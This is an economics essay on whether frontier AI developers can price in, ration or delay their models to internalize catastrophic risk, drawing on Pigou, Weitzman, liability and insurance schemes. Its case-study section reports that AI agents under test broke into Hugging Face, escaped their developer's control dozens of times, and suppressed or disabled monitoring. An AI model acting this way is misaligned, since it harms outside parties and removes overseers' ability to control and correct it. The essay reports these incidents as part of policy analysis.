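# Can AI developers internalize catastrophic risk through their own prices and deployment choices?

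## What it means for an AI developer to internalize catastrophic risk

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. It collects the revenue from its models, but if someone used one to build a biological weapon, or if the company lost control of one, most of the damage would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Economists have studied this kind of problem for about a century, largely in connection with pollution, and most of their remedies need a government to tax, regulate or impose liability. A developer might also account for some of this damage itself, through the prices it charges, the customers it admits and the models it delays or never releases. Whether that can work is an open question, and competition makes it harder because a customer whom one company turns away can go to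 another.

### Externalities and the price of a small chance of harm

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in the decision. For example, a farmer might burn the stubble off a field after harvest because burning costs $300 less than plowing it in. Each burn has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading and destroying a neighbor's $50,000 barn, so the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $500. A farmer who counts only the farm's own costs will burn the field, leaving the two households together $200 worse off on average each time. Economists call this a market failure because private decisions produce more of the activity than would be best for everyone it affects.

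A Pigouvian price, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the expected harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. In this example the charge is $500 per burn, so the farmer plows instead. If burning saved $700, the farmer would pay the charge and burn, and by this reasoning that would be the right choice because the saving is larger than the harm.

Internalizing a harm means making the decision-maker act as if it bore the harm its choice imposes on others. A tax can do this, and so can a law that makes the farmer pay for damage to the neighbor's barn. The farmer could also do it voluntarily, by treating every burn as if it cost $500 more. AI developers acting alone would have to do something like this. The obvious weakness is that the farmer pays while the neighbor gets the benefit.

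Training, running or selling a frontier model creates a catastrophic externality, a small chance of very large harm from misuse of the model or loss of control over it. Estimates of that chance rely on judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in repeated anonymous rounds. The survey defined catastrophic outcomes as those that, for example, killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would lead to such an outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize belief and are not measured frequencies. The experts also judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governance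 bodies most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives.

Suppose a company's models carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm, and so the Pigouvian charge, would be $500 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A company with twice that revenue over a full year, about $32.6 billion, could cover the charge by raising its prices about 1.5%. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, the charge would be $50 billion, more than the company's entire revenue. Both probabilities have serious defenders, so the same principle can justify either a very small price increase or a charge that would put the company out of business.

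### What a developer already stands to lose

Even an entirely selfish developer has reasons to avoid a catastrophe. It could lose its assets in lawsuits, and its customers could leave. A government could shut it down, ending its future profits. Its staff could resign or, in the worst cases, be killed in the catastrophe, along with everyone else. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned prospective investors in October 2026 that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust.

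These losses are a real motive for care, but the financial part is limited because an owner cannot lose more than the company is worth. A party that cannot pay for the full harm it causes is judgment-proof, and harm beyond the value of its assets does not deter it. If the farmer has only $10,000, the expected loss from a fire is $100 per burn instead of $500, even under a law that demands full payment for the barn, so burning to save $300 looks attractive again.

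Friedman (2025) applied the idea to AI companies in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, arguing that a developer's liability in effect stops at its ability to pay and that victims bear the remaining losses. For scale, Friedman cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion.

Let p be the yearly probability of a catastrophe, H the harm it would cause, and A what the company has to lose. Society's expected yearly loss is p × H, while the company's is at most p × A when H is larger than A. In the example above, a company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of at most $100 million a year, a fifth of society's $500 million. This share is A/H, which doesn't depend on p, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on the share.

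Real companies are now about this size. Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It has much less cash than that. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put its cash before the offering at $131 billion. It has since raised $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which would bring the total to about $250 billion if all of it went to the company. The table below uses these figures and keeps the probability at 1 in 10,000 a year.

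| Harm | What the company can lose | Society's expected yearly loss | Company's expected yearly loss, at most | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $1 trillion (round figure) | $500 million | $100 million | 20% |
| $5 trillion | $1.75 trillion (Anthropic's market value) | $500 million | $175 million | 35% |
| $5 trillion | $250 billion (cash) | $500 million | $25 million | 5% |
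| $16 trillion (the pandemic) | $1.75 trillion | $1.6 billion | $175 million | 11% |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $1.75 trillion | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | 100% |

The right measure of a developer's assets depends on whether the purpose is deterrence or compensation. If a $1.75 trillion company collapsed, its shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion, and fear of that loss might make them careful. But victims could not collect that amount, because most of the company's market value reflects expected future profits, which would disappear in the same event. The amount available for compensation would be closer to the company's cash holdings.

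The gap distorts decisions in two ways. First, society should want a safeguard that removes the whole risk for $300 million a year, but the $1 trillion company would refuse it because its own expected saving is only $100 million a year. Second, the company has no financial reason to make a catastrophe less severe if it would be ruined anyway. Cutting the harm from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion would save society an expected $250 million a year but save the company nothing.

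The largest developers are not judgment-proof for a disaster the size of Katrina (the last row of the table). They could also pay $100 billion in damages, the level at which Saeri and colleagues begin to call an outcome catastrophic. At that scale, the doubt is whether a court would hold the developer liable. Friedman concedes that a scheme for sharing out liability achieves little if courts rarely find anyone liable.

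Insurance usually closes part of such a gap because an insurer pays what the policyholder cannot and charges riskier policyholders more. Anthropic warned investors that a single insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, EconoTimes reported. Friedman's alternative is a law that would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot, with each one's share depending on how risky it is. Anthropic and OpenAI together would still fall short of $5 trillion. EconoTimes put OpenAI's latest target for its private valuation at $1.25 trillion, which brings the two companies' total to $3 trillion. Including larger technology companies would help, but a developer cannot set up this arrangement alone because it requires legislation.

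Two motives fall outside this financial calculation. Executives and staff care about their own lives and families regardless of the share price, although they too are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. Some developers have also taken on a legal duty to consider more than their shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must balance its stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects.

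### A small real case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. (An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's summary of a complaint California later filed, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets. By late July, OpenAI had also found breaches of four other services.

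OpenAI's test imposed a clear but minor externality on Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision to run it and had to clean up afterward. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police, with its own teams working around the clock. Nobody died and the platform kept running.

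OpenAI paid for some of the consequences itself. Its investigation used 3 million hours of AI chip time, worth between $4 million and $15 million according to experts cited in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). That may overstate the cost, since OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. Forlini also expected the company's handling of the affair to affect its share price when it went public.

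Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had not agreed by July 27, Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). On July 31, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the two companies were having "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took Delangue to be hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. If so, harm can stay external even when the company that caused it is not judgment-proof. OpenAI could easily have paid this sum, but Hugging Face may have been unable to afford the lawsuit.

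California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, though it had made only 27 of those cases public. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That objection has some merit, since Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face break-in and found three similar cases.

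Even if California won everything it seeks, the result would not be a Pigouvian price, which would be based on the harm OpenAI's tests could be expected to do to outsiders. The state wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of its unfair competition law. The penalty would depend on how the court counts violations, and the surrendered profits would depend on what OpenAI earned, so neither would be based on expected harm.

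### Three levers and three stages

A developer acting alone has three options. It can raise its prices, ration access, or delay or withhold a model. One way to ration access is gated access, which means supplying a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted customers. Risk arises at three stages: while the company trains and tests a model, while it uses the model internally (including for research on the next one), and once outsiders can use it. Most of these options reduce risk only at the last stage.

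| | Training and testing | Internal deployment | Outside deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices for customers | No direct effect | No direct effect | Less use, if customers respond to price |
| Rationing access | No direct effect | Works only if the company also restricts its own staff and agents | Keeps out customers who fail the vetting |
| Delaying or withholding release | No effect, as the model already exists | No effect; internal use can continue | Prevents it for as long as the delay lasts |
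| Delaying training | Postpones the risk | Postpones the risk | Postpones the risk |

The break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the first column. The agents were experimental models undergoing a security evaluation, and no customer was involved. Doubling prices and vetting every user would have made no difference. A later start or better containment might have helped, but containment is ordinary safety spending, separate from all three levers. OpenAI chose containment afterward, adding more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The second column also has a recent case. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

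A company could in principle extend pricing to the first two stages by charging its own divisions an internal fee for harm they cause. A research team would then pay the fee for a dangerous training run out of its own budget and might decide against the run.

Each lever also has a drawback for the company. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could affect its competitive position and customer relationships. Some of the safety gain may also be lost to leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves to other suppliers instead of ending.

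A developer also has to choose a price, a customer list or a release date before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organizations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. A developer setting its own charge for risk faces much the same dilemma. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use, and dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, but the report found that most risk management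 was still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements. Where it stays voluntary, the company estimates the risk itself and would have to pay more if its estimate were higher.

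## Economic theory of a single developer: the right price, and when to ration instead

A developer that has no competitors and wants to count other people's losses as its own could charge what an extra unit of use costs to supply, plus the expected harm that unit does to outsiders. This rule works well when all uses of a model are about equally dangerous. When a few users account for nearly all of the danger, by the same reasoning, the developer would turn them away.

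### The price without rivals

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than the average word. Let q be the number of tokens sold in a year, in millions, and B(q) the total value customers get from them. Each million tokens costs the company c to supply and causes expected harm h to outsiders. Society's net gain is B(q) − cq − hq, which is largest when the value of the last million tokens equals c + h. Customers stop buying when another million tokens would be worth less than the price, so a price of c + h leads them to buy the amount that maximizes society's net gain.

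To put a number on h, suppose customers' use of a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If customers use 100 trillion tokens a year, or 100 million batches of a million, h is $1 per million tokens. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, h is $100. A model that costs $2 per million tokens to run should sell for $3 in the first case and $102 in the second.

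The charge should cover only harm to outsiders, because customers already take their own possible losses into account. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides how widely to deploy AI when more capable systems also get broader access to its data. If a security breach would be damaging enough, the company may use less AI when the AI improves, even without a surcharge. Where breaches also hurt people outside the company, it would be better for society if the company held back in more cases, and h is meant to cover the difference.

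The charge should also reflect the harm from one more unit, which can differ from the average. Suppose most of the danger came from putting the model online at all, for example because thieves might then steal it. Another million tokens would add almost nothing to the risk, so h would be close to zero, and a charge of h would leave out almost all of the $100 million. The developer would instead have to decide whether to release the model at all, which would be worthwhile only if customers' total benefit exceeded the running costs by more than $100 million a year.

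### When a few users carry the danger

The $1 charge is the same for a recipe request as for a request for help growing a pathogen, as if both were equally risky. Suppose instead that one token in a million carries all the risk. The $100 million of expected harm then comes from 100 million tokens a year, or 100 batches of a million, so the right charge is $1 million per million tokens on these and zero on the rest. A dangerous conversation of 50,000 tokens would cost $50,000, which for almost any customer amounts to a refusal. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100, the same conversation would cost $5 million.

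In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott considered a factory whose smoke harms a nearby business and showed that the tax should normally fall on the smoke. Economists had assumed that it should fall on the factory's product, which is correct only under restrictive conditions. For an AI developer, tokens correspond to the product and dangerous use to the smoke.

A uniform surcharge works badly because an attacker may need few tokens and be willing to pay almost anything for them. Someone who used 10 million tokens to plan an attack would pay an extra $10 under the $1 charge and $1,000 under the $100 charge. A hospital chain using 10 billion tokens for its paperwork would pay an extra $10,000 or $1 million. The surcharge might well lead the hospitals to cut back but probably wouldn't deter the attacker.

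Screening can do much better, though it also has costs. In the case where the yearly chance is 1 in 100 and the expected harm is $10 billion, suppose the $100 surcharge drives away half of all harmless use. If the customers who leave valued each million tokens at an average of $30 above the old price, they lose $1.5 billion a year, and the risk doesn't fall at all if the dangerous users stay. Suppose instead that the developer keeps its old price and screens requests, blocking 90% of dangerous use and, by mistake, 1% of harmless use. If harmless use is worth an average of $100 per million tokens beyond its price, the mistakes cost customers $100 million, but the screen removes $9 billion of expected harm.

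If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the same screen would remove only $90 million of expected harm and still cost customers $100 million, making it slightly worse than doing nothing. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless use, the cost would fall to $10 million and the screen would be worthwhile again. Gated access is one way to reduce these mistakes, since a biologist whom an automatic filter refuses could apply for vetting.

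When a developer can recognize dangerous requests, there is little justification for answering them at $1 per token instead of refusing. The farmer who burned stubble gained a real saving, but a terrorist's satisfaction is not a benefit that anyone should want to trade against other people's lives. A hostile government could also easily afford the fee. Charging makes more sense for legitimate but risky work, such as vaccine research, because the customer's gain counts and a high price would discourage careless or trivial use.

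### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when an organization should control an activity by setting a price and when it should set the amount directly. He showed that the two give the same result if the organization knows everything relevant. They differ when it is unsure how people will respond. A price then leaves the amount uncertain, while a fixed amount leaves the cost uncertain.

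Weitzman described the activity as something desirable, such as clean air. Here it would be safety, measured by how much dangerous use the developer prevents. The cost of safety, C, is the value that customers lose when they use the model less, and its benefit, B, is the harm avoided. The advantage of a price over a fixed amount is approximately

σ² / (2C″²) × (B″ + C″)

where σ² measures the developer's uncertainty about the cost of an extra unit of safety. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as safety increases, and is positive. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of an extra unit changes, and is negative because the first precautions usually achieve the most. A fixed amount is therefore better exactly when benefits curve more sharply than costs. For example, let σ² be 4 and C″ be 1. If B″ is −0.5, the formula gives +1 and the price is better. If B″ is −3, it gives −4 and the fixed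 amount is better.

Suppose a developer wants about 100 laboratories to have a biology model with fewer safeguards and guesses that a fee of $50,000 a year will attract that many, but 160 sign up. If each laboratory adds the same small risk, the error matters little, and the extra 60 evidently value the model highly. But if the developer's staff can supervise only 120 laboratories properly, and the danger rises steeply beyond that, the error could be disastrous. A limit of 100 would have prevented it but turned away some useful work. Weitzman's example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide aircraft is wasteful, but offering a fee might bring too few.

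Prices work better relative to quotas when many independent parties supply the same thing, because a single price leads those with the lowest costs to supply more of it. A developer's many ordinary customers are in this position when they supply reductions in use, and the developer has little idea which of them could most easily use the model less. If they all pose a similar small risk, a surcharge will do better than a quota at getting the largest reductions from the customers who can most easily make them.

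Another of Weitzman's results favors quotas for AI. Quotas do better when the cost and the benefit of an extra unit tend to be high at the same time. This is likely for AI because greater capability tends to make a model both more useful to customers and more dangerous. If a new model turned out better than its developer expected, customers would pay the surcharge and keep using it heavily when limiting its use would be most valuable.

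The developer has to estimate risk whether it sets a price or a quantity. Weitzman stressed that choosing the right quantity takes the same information as choosing the right price. He also observed that companies almost never managed their divisions by setting internal prices and letting each division maximize its profit. Ford and General Motors had run limited trials about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. This counts against relying on an internal fee to restrain a research team, although some companies have since charged their divisions for carbon emissions.

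### Losses with no clear upper limit

The calculations so far assume a single possible catastrophe of known size. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers a range of possible disasters with no obvious upper limit to their severity. Human height has a thin tail, meaning that extreme values become rare so quickly that ignoring them hardly affects the average. With a fat tail, the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly, and they can dominate the average. Weitzman argued that unfamiliar catastrophes tend to have fat tails, because we can learn little from past experience about events far outside it. Under his assumptions, no amount of data gives a reliable figure for the expected loss, because the answer always depends on an assumed limit to how bad things could get. He called this result the dismal theorem.

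A simplified version in dollars shows the difficulty. Suppose, as before, that the chance of harm of at least $1 trillion is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the chance falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in harm. The developer has to choose a cap and count any larger harm as equal to it.

| Largest harm counted | Expected yearly harm | Charge per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $1.00 |
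| $10 trillion | $330 million | $3.30 |
| $100 trillion | $561 million | $5.61 |
| $1,000 trillion | $791 million | $7.91 |

Each further step adds about $230 million, so choosing the limit effectively sets the price. If large disasters were even slightly more likely, the charge would rise faster.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to many kinds of uncertainty, though he agreed with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters. It is unclear which of them is closer to the truth about AI. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a few other catastrophes to which his argument might apply. He thought climate change was more worrying than any of them, but admitted this was perhaps little more than intuition.

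The dispute matters much more for a uniform price than for screening. The price of ordinary use rises almost eightfold across the table. If one token in a million carries all the risk, the fee for the dangerous 50,000-token conversation rises from $50,000 to about $400,000, but the developer should refuse the conversation in either case.

### A monopolist already sells too little

A developer without rivals would normally charge more than c + h even if it cared nothing for outsiders, because it makes more profit by selling less at a higher price. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that adding a charge for harm can therefore further reduce sales that are already too low.

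Suppose customers would buy q units at a price of 10 − q dollars, and each unit costs $2 to supply. The monopolist earns the most by selling 4 units at $6. The table compares those 4 units with the output best for society at three levels of outside harm.

| Outside harm per unit | Best output for society | Monopolist's output, no charge | Monopolist's output, full charge | Charge that gives the best output |
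|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | −$6 (a subsidy) |
| $4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | $0 |
| $6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | $4 |

If the harm is $1, a full charge leaves society worse off. If it is $4, the monopolist already happens to sell the right amount by maximizing profit. If it is $6, the full charge cuts sales too much, but society is still better off than with no charge. Goel and Hsieh (1997) similarly concluded in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* that the charge can still be useful under monopoly if the monopoly distorts the market only slightly.

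A developer that wants to internalize risk should compare its whole price with the right price before adding a charge for risk. In the first row, the right price is $3 and the monopolist charges $6, so the developer should cut its price. In practice it may be unable to go that low, because it also has to recover the cost of training the model, which c leaves out. Buchanan's objection is strongest when the risk is small compared with the existing profit margin, and it hardly matters if the right charge for risk is $100 and the margin is a few dollars.

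### Testing before a wide release

A developer can also start with a small release and learn from it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) analyze this choice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a model with one developer, N identical households and two periods. Every household gets the same value from a license, net of any harm to itself, and the developer charges exactly that value. This assumption removes Buchanan's problem, because a monopolist that can charge everyone the most they would pay has no reason to sell less. But each license also harms every household and the developer, whether or not they use the product.

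For instance, suppose 999 households would each gain $100 from a license, and each license does 50 cents of expected harm to every household and to the developer. The total expected harm is $500 per license, which exceeds the $100 gain, so nobody should have one. The developer counts only its own 50 cents and sells to everyone. Society should accept at most 10 cents of expected harm per person from each license, but the developer would accept up to $100. Whenever the harm lies between those figures, the developer releases a product it should withhold.

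At the start, nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer can sell a limited number of licenses in the first period, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing, and then decide in the second period whether to release the product widely or withdraw it. A bigger test is more likely to reveal the harm but also exposes people to more of it. Even a selfish developer runs tests when it is worried enough, because the information is useful to it, but it runs them on too many people.

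Two kinds of Pigouvian tax might correct this. The first makes the developer pay for damage after it happens, roughly as liability does. It works if the developer can pay and shares society's view of the risk. An optimistic developer expects to pay little, and one that thinks harm is impossible will release the product however high the tax is. The second kind charges in advance, using the regulator's estimate of the harm. But the ideal tax also depends on what the developer believes, since a pessimist already holds back a little to protect itself, so a smaller tax is enough. Developers would therefore have a reason to feign pessimism to pay less. If the tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue, charging in advance still leads to the right decision about wide release, but the tests remain too large.

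Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control avoids these problems. A regulator caps the size of the test, then approves or forbids wide release based on the results. In their model this gives the best possible outcome even when developers hide their beliefs and have limited liability. In an earlier version of the work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chose how far to advance beyond existing technology, and testing with approval could not guarantee that it chose well. Controls on release may therefore leave development too fast.

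A developer acting alone could copy the two stages, and it would at least know its own beliefs. But it would have no protection against its own optimism, because it would both choose the size of the test and judge the results. The model also makes staged release look safer than it would be for catastrophic misuse. It assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that the developer can reverse a release. But one participant in a small trial might cause a disaster, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

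### Shareholders who would accept a lower profit

A company's owners might object that, as the economist Milton Friedman and his followers held, companies should make money and leave externalities to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, answer that many shareholders care about harm to others as well as money, so a company that serves them should consider both, even if its market value suffers.

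Friedman's separation works for charity, because a company can pay out its profits and let shareholders donate them. Hart and Zingales argue that it often fails when the business itself does the harm, and give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders can't use their dividends to undo a shooting, or a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause.

Shareholders can express such preferences by voting. The earlier safeguard costs $300 million a year and removes $500 million of expected harm to society. An investor with one-millionth of the company's shares would give up $300 a year for it, and might vote for it even if only slightly altruistic. An investor with a tenth of the shares would give up $30 million a year, and would have to care much more about the harm to vote the same way. The outcome therefore depends on who holds the votes, and investors who worry about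 AI risk may never buy the shares. Still, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) points to a sharp rise in shareholder pressure over environmental and social issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value.

### Where the money goes

In the example, a surcharge of $1 per million tokens would raise about $100 million a year. The surcharge affects customers the same way whatever the developer does with the money, but the developer's incentives depend on who ends up with it.

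A tax would reward the company for reducing the harm, but if the company keeps the surcharge as profit, it has little reason to become safer. If its engineers halved the risk, it would have to halve the surcharge and would lose about $50 million a year in revenue.

Spending the money on safety avoids that problem and may reduce the risk directly, but it is hard to know whether the company would have spent it anyway. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). One of them could relabel $100 million of its existing budget without spending any more on safety. Its board could also cancel the commitment at any time.

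Insurance brings in an outsider that loses money if it underestimates the risk. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, argues that this would restrain overly optimistic developers, since an insurer's business is to be cautious. But he also says existing policies tend to cap coverage at around $10 billion, which is 1% of the $1 trillion catastrophe.

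An insured company also has less to lose, and so less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing more than make up for this. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, sees considerable potential for insurance to reduce harm from frontier AI, but doubts that it will do so unless the law requires developers to insure. Trout favors a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), covering a few large developers for catastrophic risks only. The requirement would also rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they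 insure, because a premium paid to a captive effectively stays within the company.

A developer has little financial reason to buy much of this cover voluntarily. It is judgment-proof for the largest harms, meaning it could not pay for them in full, so insurance beyond the value of its assets would benefit only the victims. The developer could also let the policy lapse if the premium rose, which might be just when the insurer had noticed a greater danger.

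A posted bond would be harder to abandon. The developer might deposit $10 billion with an independent trustee, who would pay victims after a specified event and otherwise return the money at the end of a fixed term. If the company could earn 5 percentage points more by investing the money itself, the deposit would cost it $500 million a year. The bond would add little deterrence for a company with much more than $10 billion in assets, since a court could take the money anyway. But it could pay victims faster. If the terms were clear enough, victims like Hugging Face, which may have been unable to afford a lawsuit, could collect without one.

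With a catastrophe bond, outside investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the money pays for damages and the investors lose it. AI Frontiers proposes that developers issue such bonds for AI, with a coupon that rises or falls with an independent rating of each company's safety. Without that link, the bond would mainly move the loss from the developer to investors, with the same moral hazard as ordinary insurance.

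The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year but a coupon of 10–14%, because investors demand extra for a risk that nobody can measure well. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could then support $350–500 million of cover, which might grow to $3–5 billion. Even $5 billion is only half a percent of $1 trillion. At the same coupon, $1 trillion of cover would cost $100–140 billion a year, several times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. The coupon should be lower for a rarer disaster, but how much lower would depend on how far investors trusted the estimate of its probability.

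A developer can't take back investors' money during the life of the bond, so this commitment is firmer than a promise to spend on safety. But the developer still decides how large the bond is and whether to issue another, and it can propose a definition of disaster that is unlikely to be met. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license.

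### Liability imposed from outside

Weil would go further and make developers pay for harm even when they had been careful, a rule known as strict liability. Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts, so Weil would add punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In one of Weil's examples, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second.

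Courts would spread this $81 billion over the smaller accidents that the system was likely to cause. If ten were expected, each would carry about $8 billion in punitive damages, which a large developer could pay. If there were only a 1 in 10 chance of a single accident, that accident would have to carry $810 billion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. The scheme therefore works best if smaller accidents tend to come before catastrophes. It would also require changes to US law, which reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness and limits their size relative to ordinary damages.

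Weil prefers liability to a Pigouvian tax because the risks of AI systems vary too much. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can tax it at a single rate. Two AI models of the same size may pose very different risks, and a tax on size would not reward developers for taking care. Weil would pair liability with compulsory insurance. A regulator would decide how much cover a system needed, and the developer could release the system only if an insurer offered a policy the developer could afford. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a fixed formula, in which damages would rise with the number of warning signs from a checklist that were present in an accident. Weil told AXRP that this looked arbitrary and would still leave much to the judgment of courts.

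Friedman's plan for shared residual liability deals more directly with the limit on a single company's assets by making other developers pay what the responsible one cannot. In the plan's simplest form, the others would owe nothing until the responsible company had spent all its own money, so it would still have a reason to be careful. Each developer would also have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them. At present a company earns little from giving such tools away, even though they might prevent another company's disaster.

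Friedman suggests calculating each developer's share from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure but mostly reflect company size. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe the same share, so the formula would also need a measure of care, such as the safety rating proposed for catastrophe bonds.

Friedman expects that developers facing shared liability might form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done despite competing with one another. Economically, AI companies could set one up now. But without a law imposing shared liability, no company owes anything for a competitor's catastrophe, and the most careful company would gain the least from sharing its losses with the rest.

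## Economic models of competing developers

If a developer raises its prices or turns customers away, those customers can go to a rival. When it slows its own research, rivals may slow down too, carry on as before or speed up. Economists have studied these reactions in models of AI races and reached different conclusions about how much one company's restraint can achieve.

### When a restriction moves the harm elsewhere

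Let s be the leakage from a restriction, the share of the restricted use that moves to rivals, and let k be the harm that each use does there, relative to the harm it did at the developer that restricted it. If the restricted use would have done harm H, total harm changes by

skH − H = −H(1 − sk)

so it falls only if s × k is less than 1.

Suppose a developer stops use that would have done 100 units of harm, and 80% of that use moves to a rival whose model is 1.5 times as harmful. The rival's new customers do 80 × 1.5 = 120 units of harm, so the restriction raises total harm by 20. If the two models were equally harmful, the total would fall by 20. If the rival's model were still 1.5 times as harmful but only half the use moved, the total would fall by 25.

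Leakage also changes the right surcharge, which was $1 per million tokens in the earlier example without rivals. Each million tokens that the developer's customers give up now prevents 1 − sk dollars of harm. If 80% of lost use goes to an equally harmful rival that charges just its running costs (s = 0.8, k = 1), the right surcharge is 20 cents. If that rival is 1.5 times as harmful (k = 1.5), the surcharge is −20 cents, so the developer should cut its price to win customers back. A developer could easily use this argument to justify selling more, so it matters who estimates s and k.

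Refusing dangerous requests is less exposed to the problem than a general price rise. An attacker whom one developer refuses may switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one that anyone can download, but k is at most 1 if that model is no more useful to the attacker. In the worst case, every attacker switches, so the refusals prevent no harm and inconvenience some harmless users who are refused by mistake. A general price rise also drives away ordinary customers, whose money then helps the rival pay for its next model. If the rival is more reckless, k should include the extra danger from that model, which is much harder to estimate.

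### Racing by cutting corners

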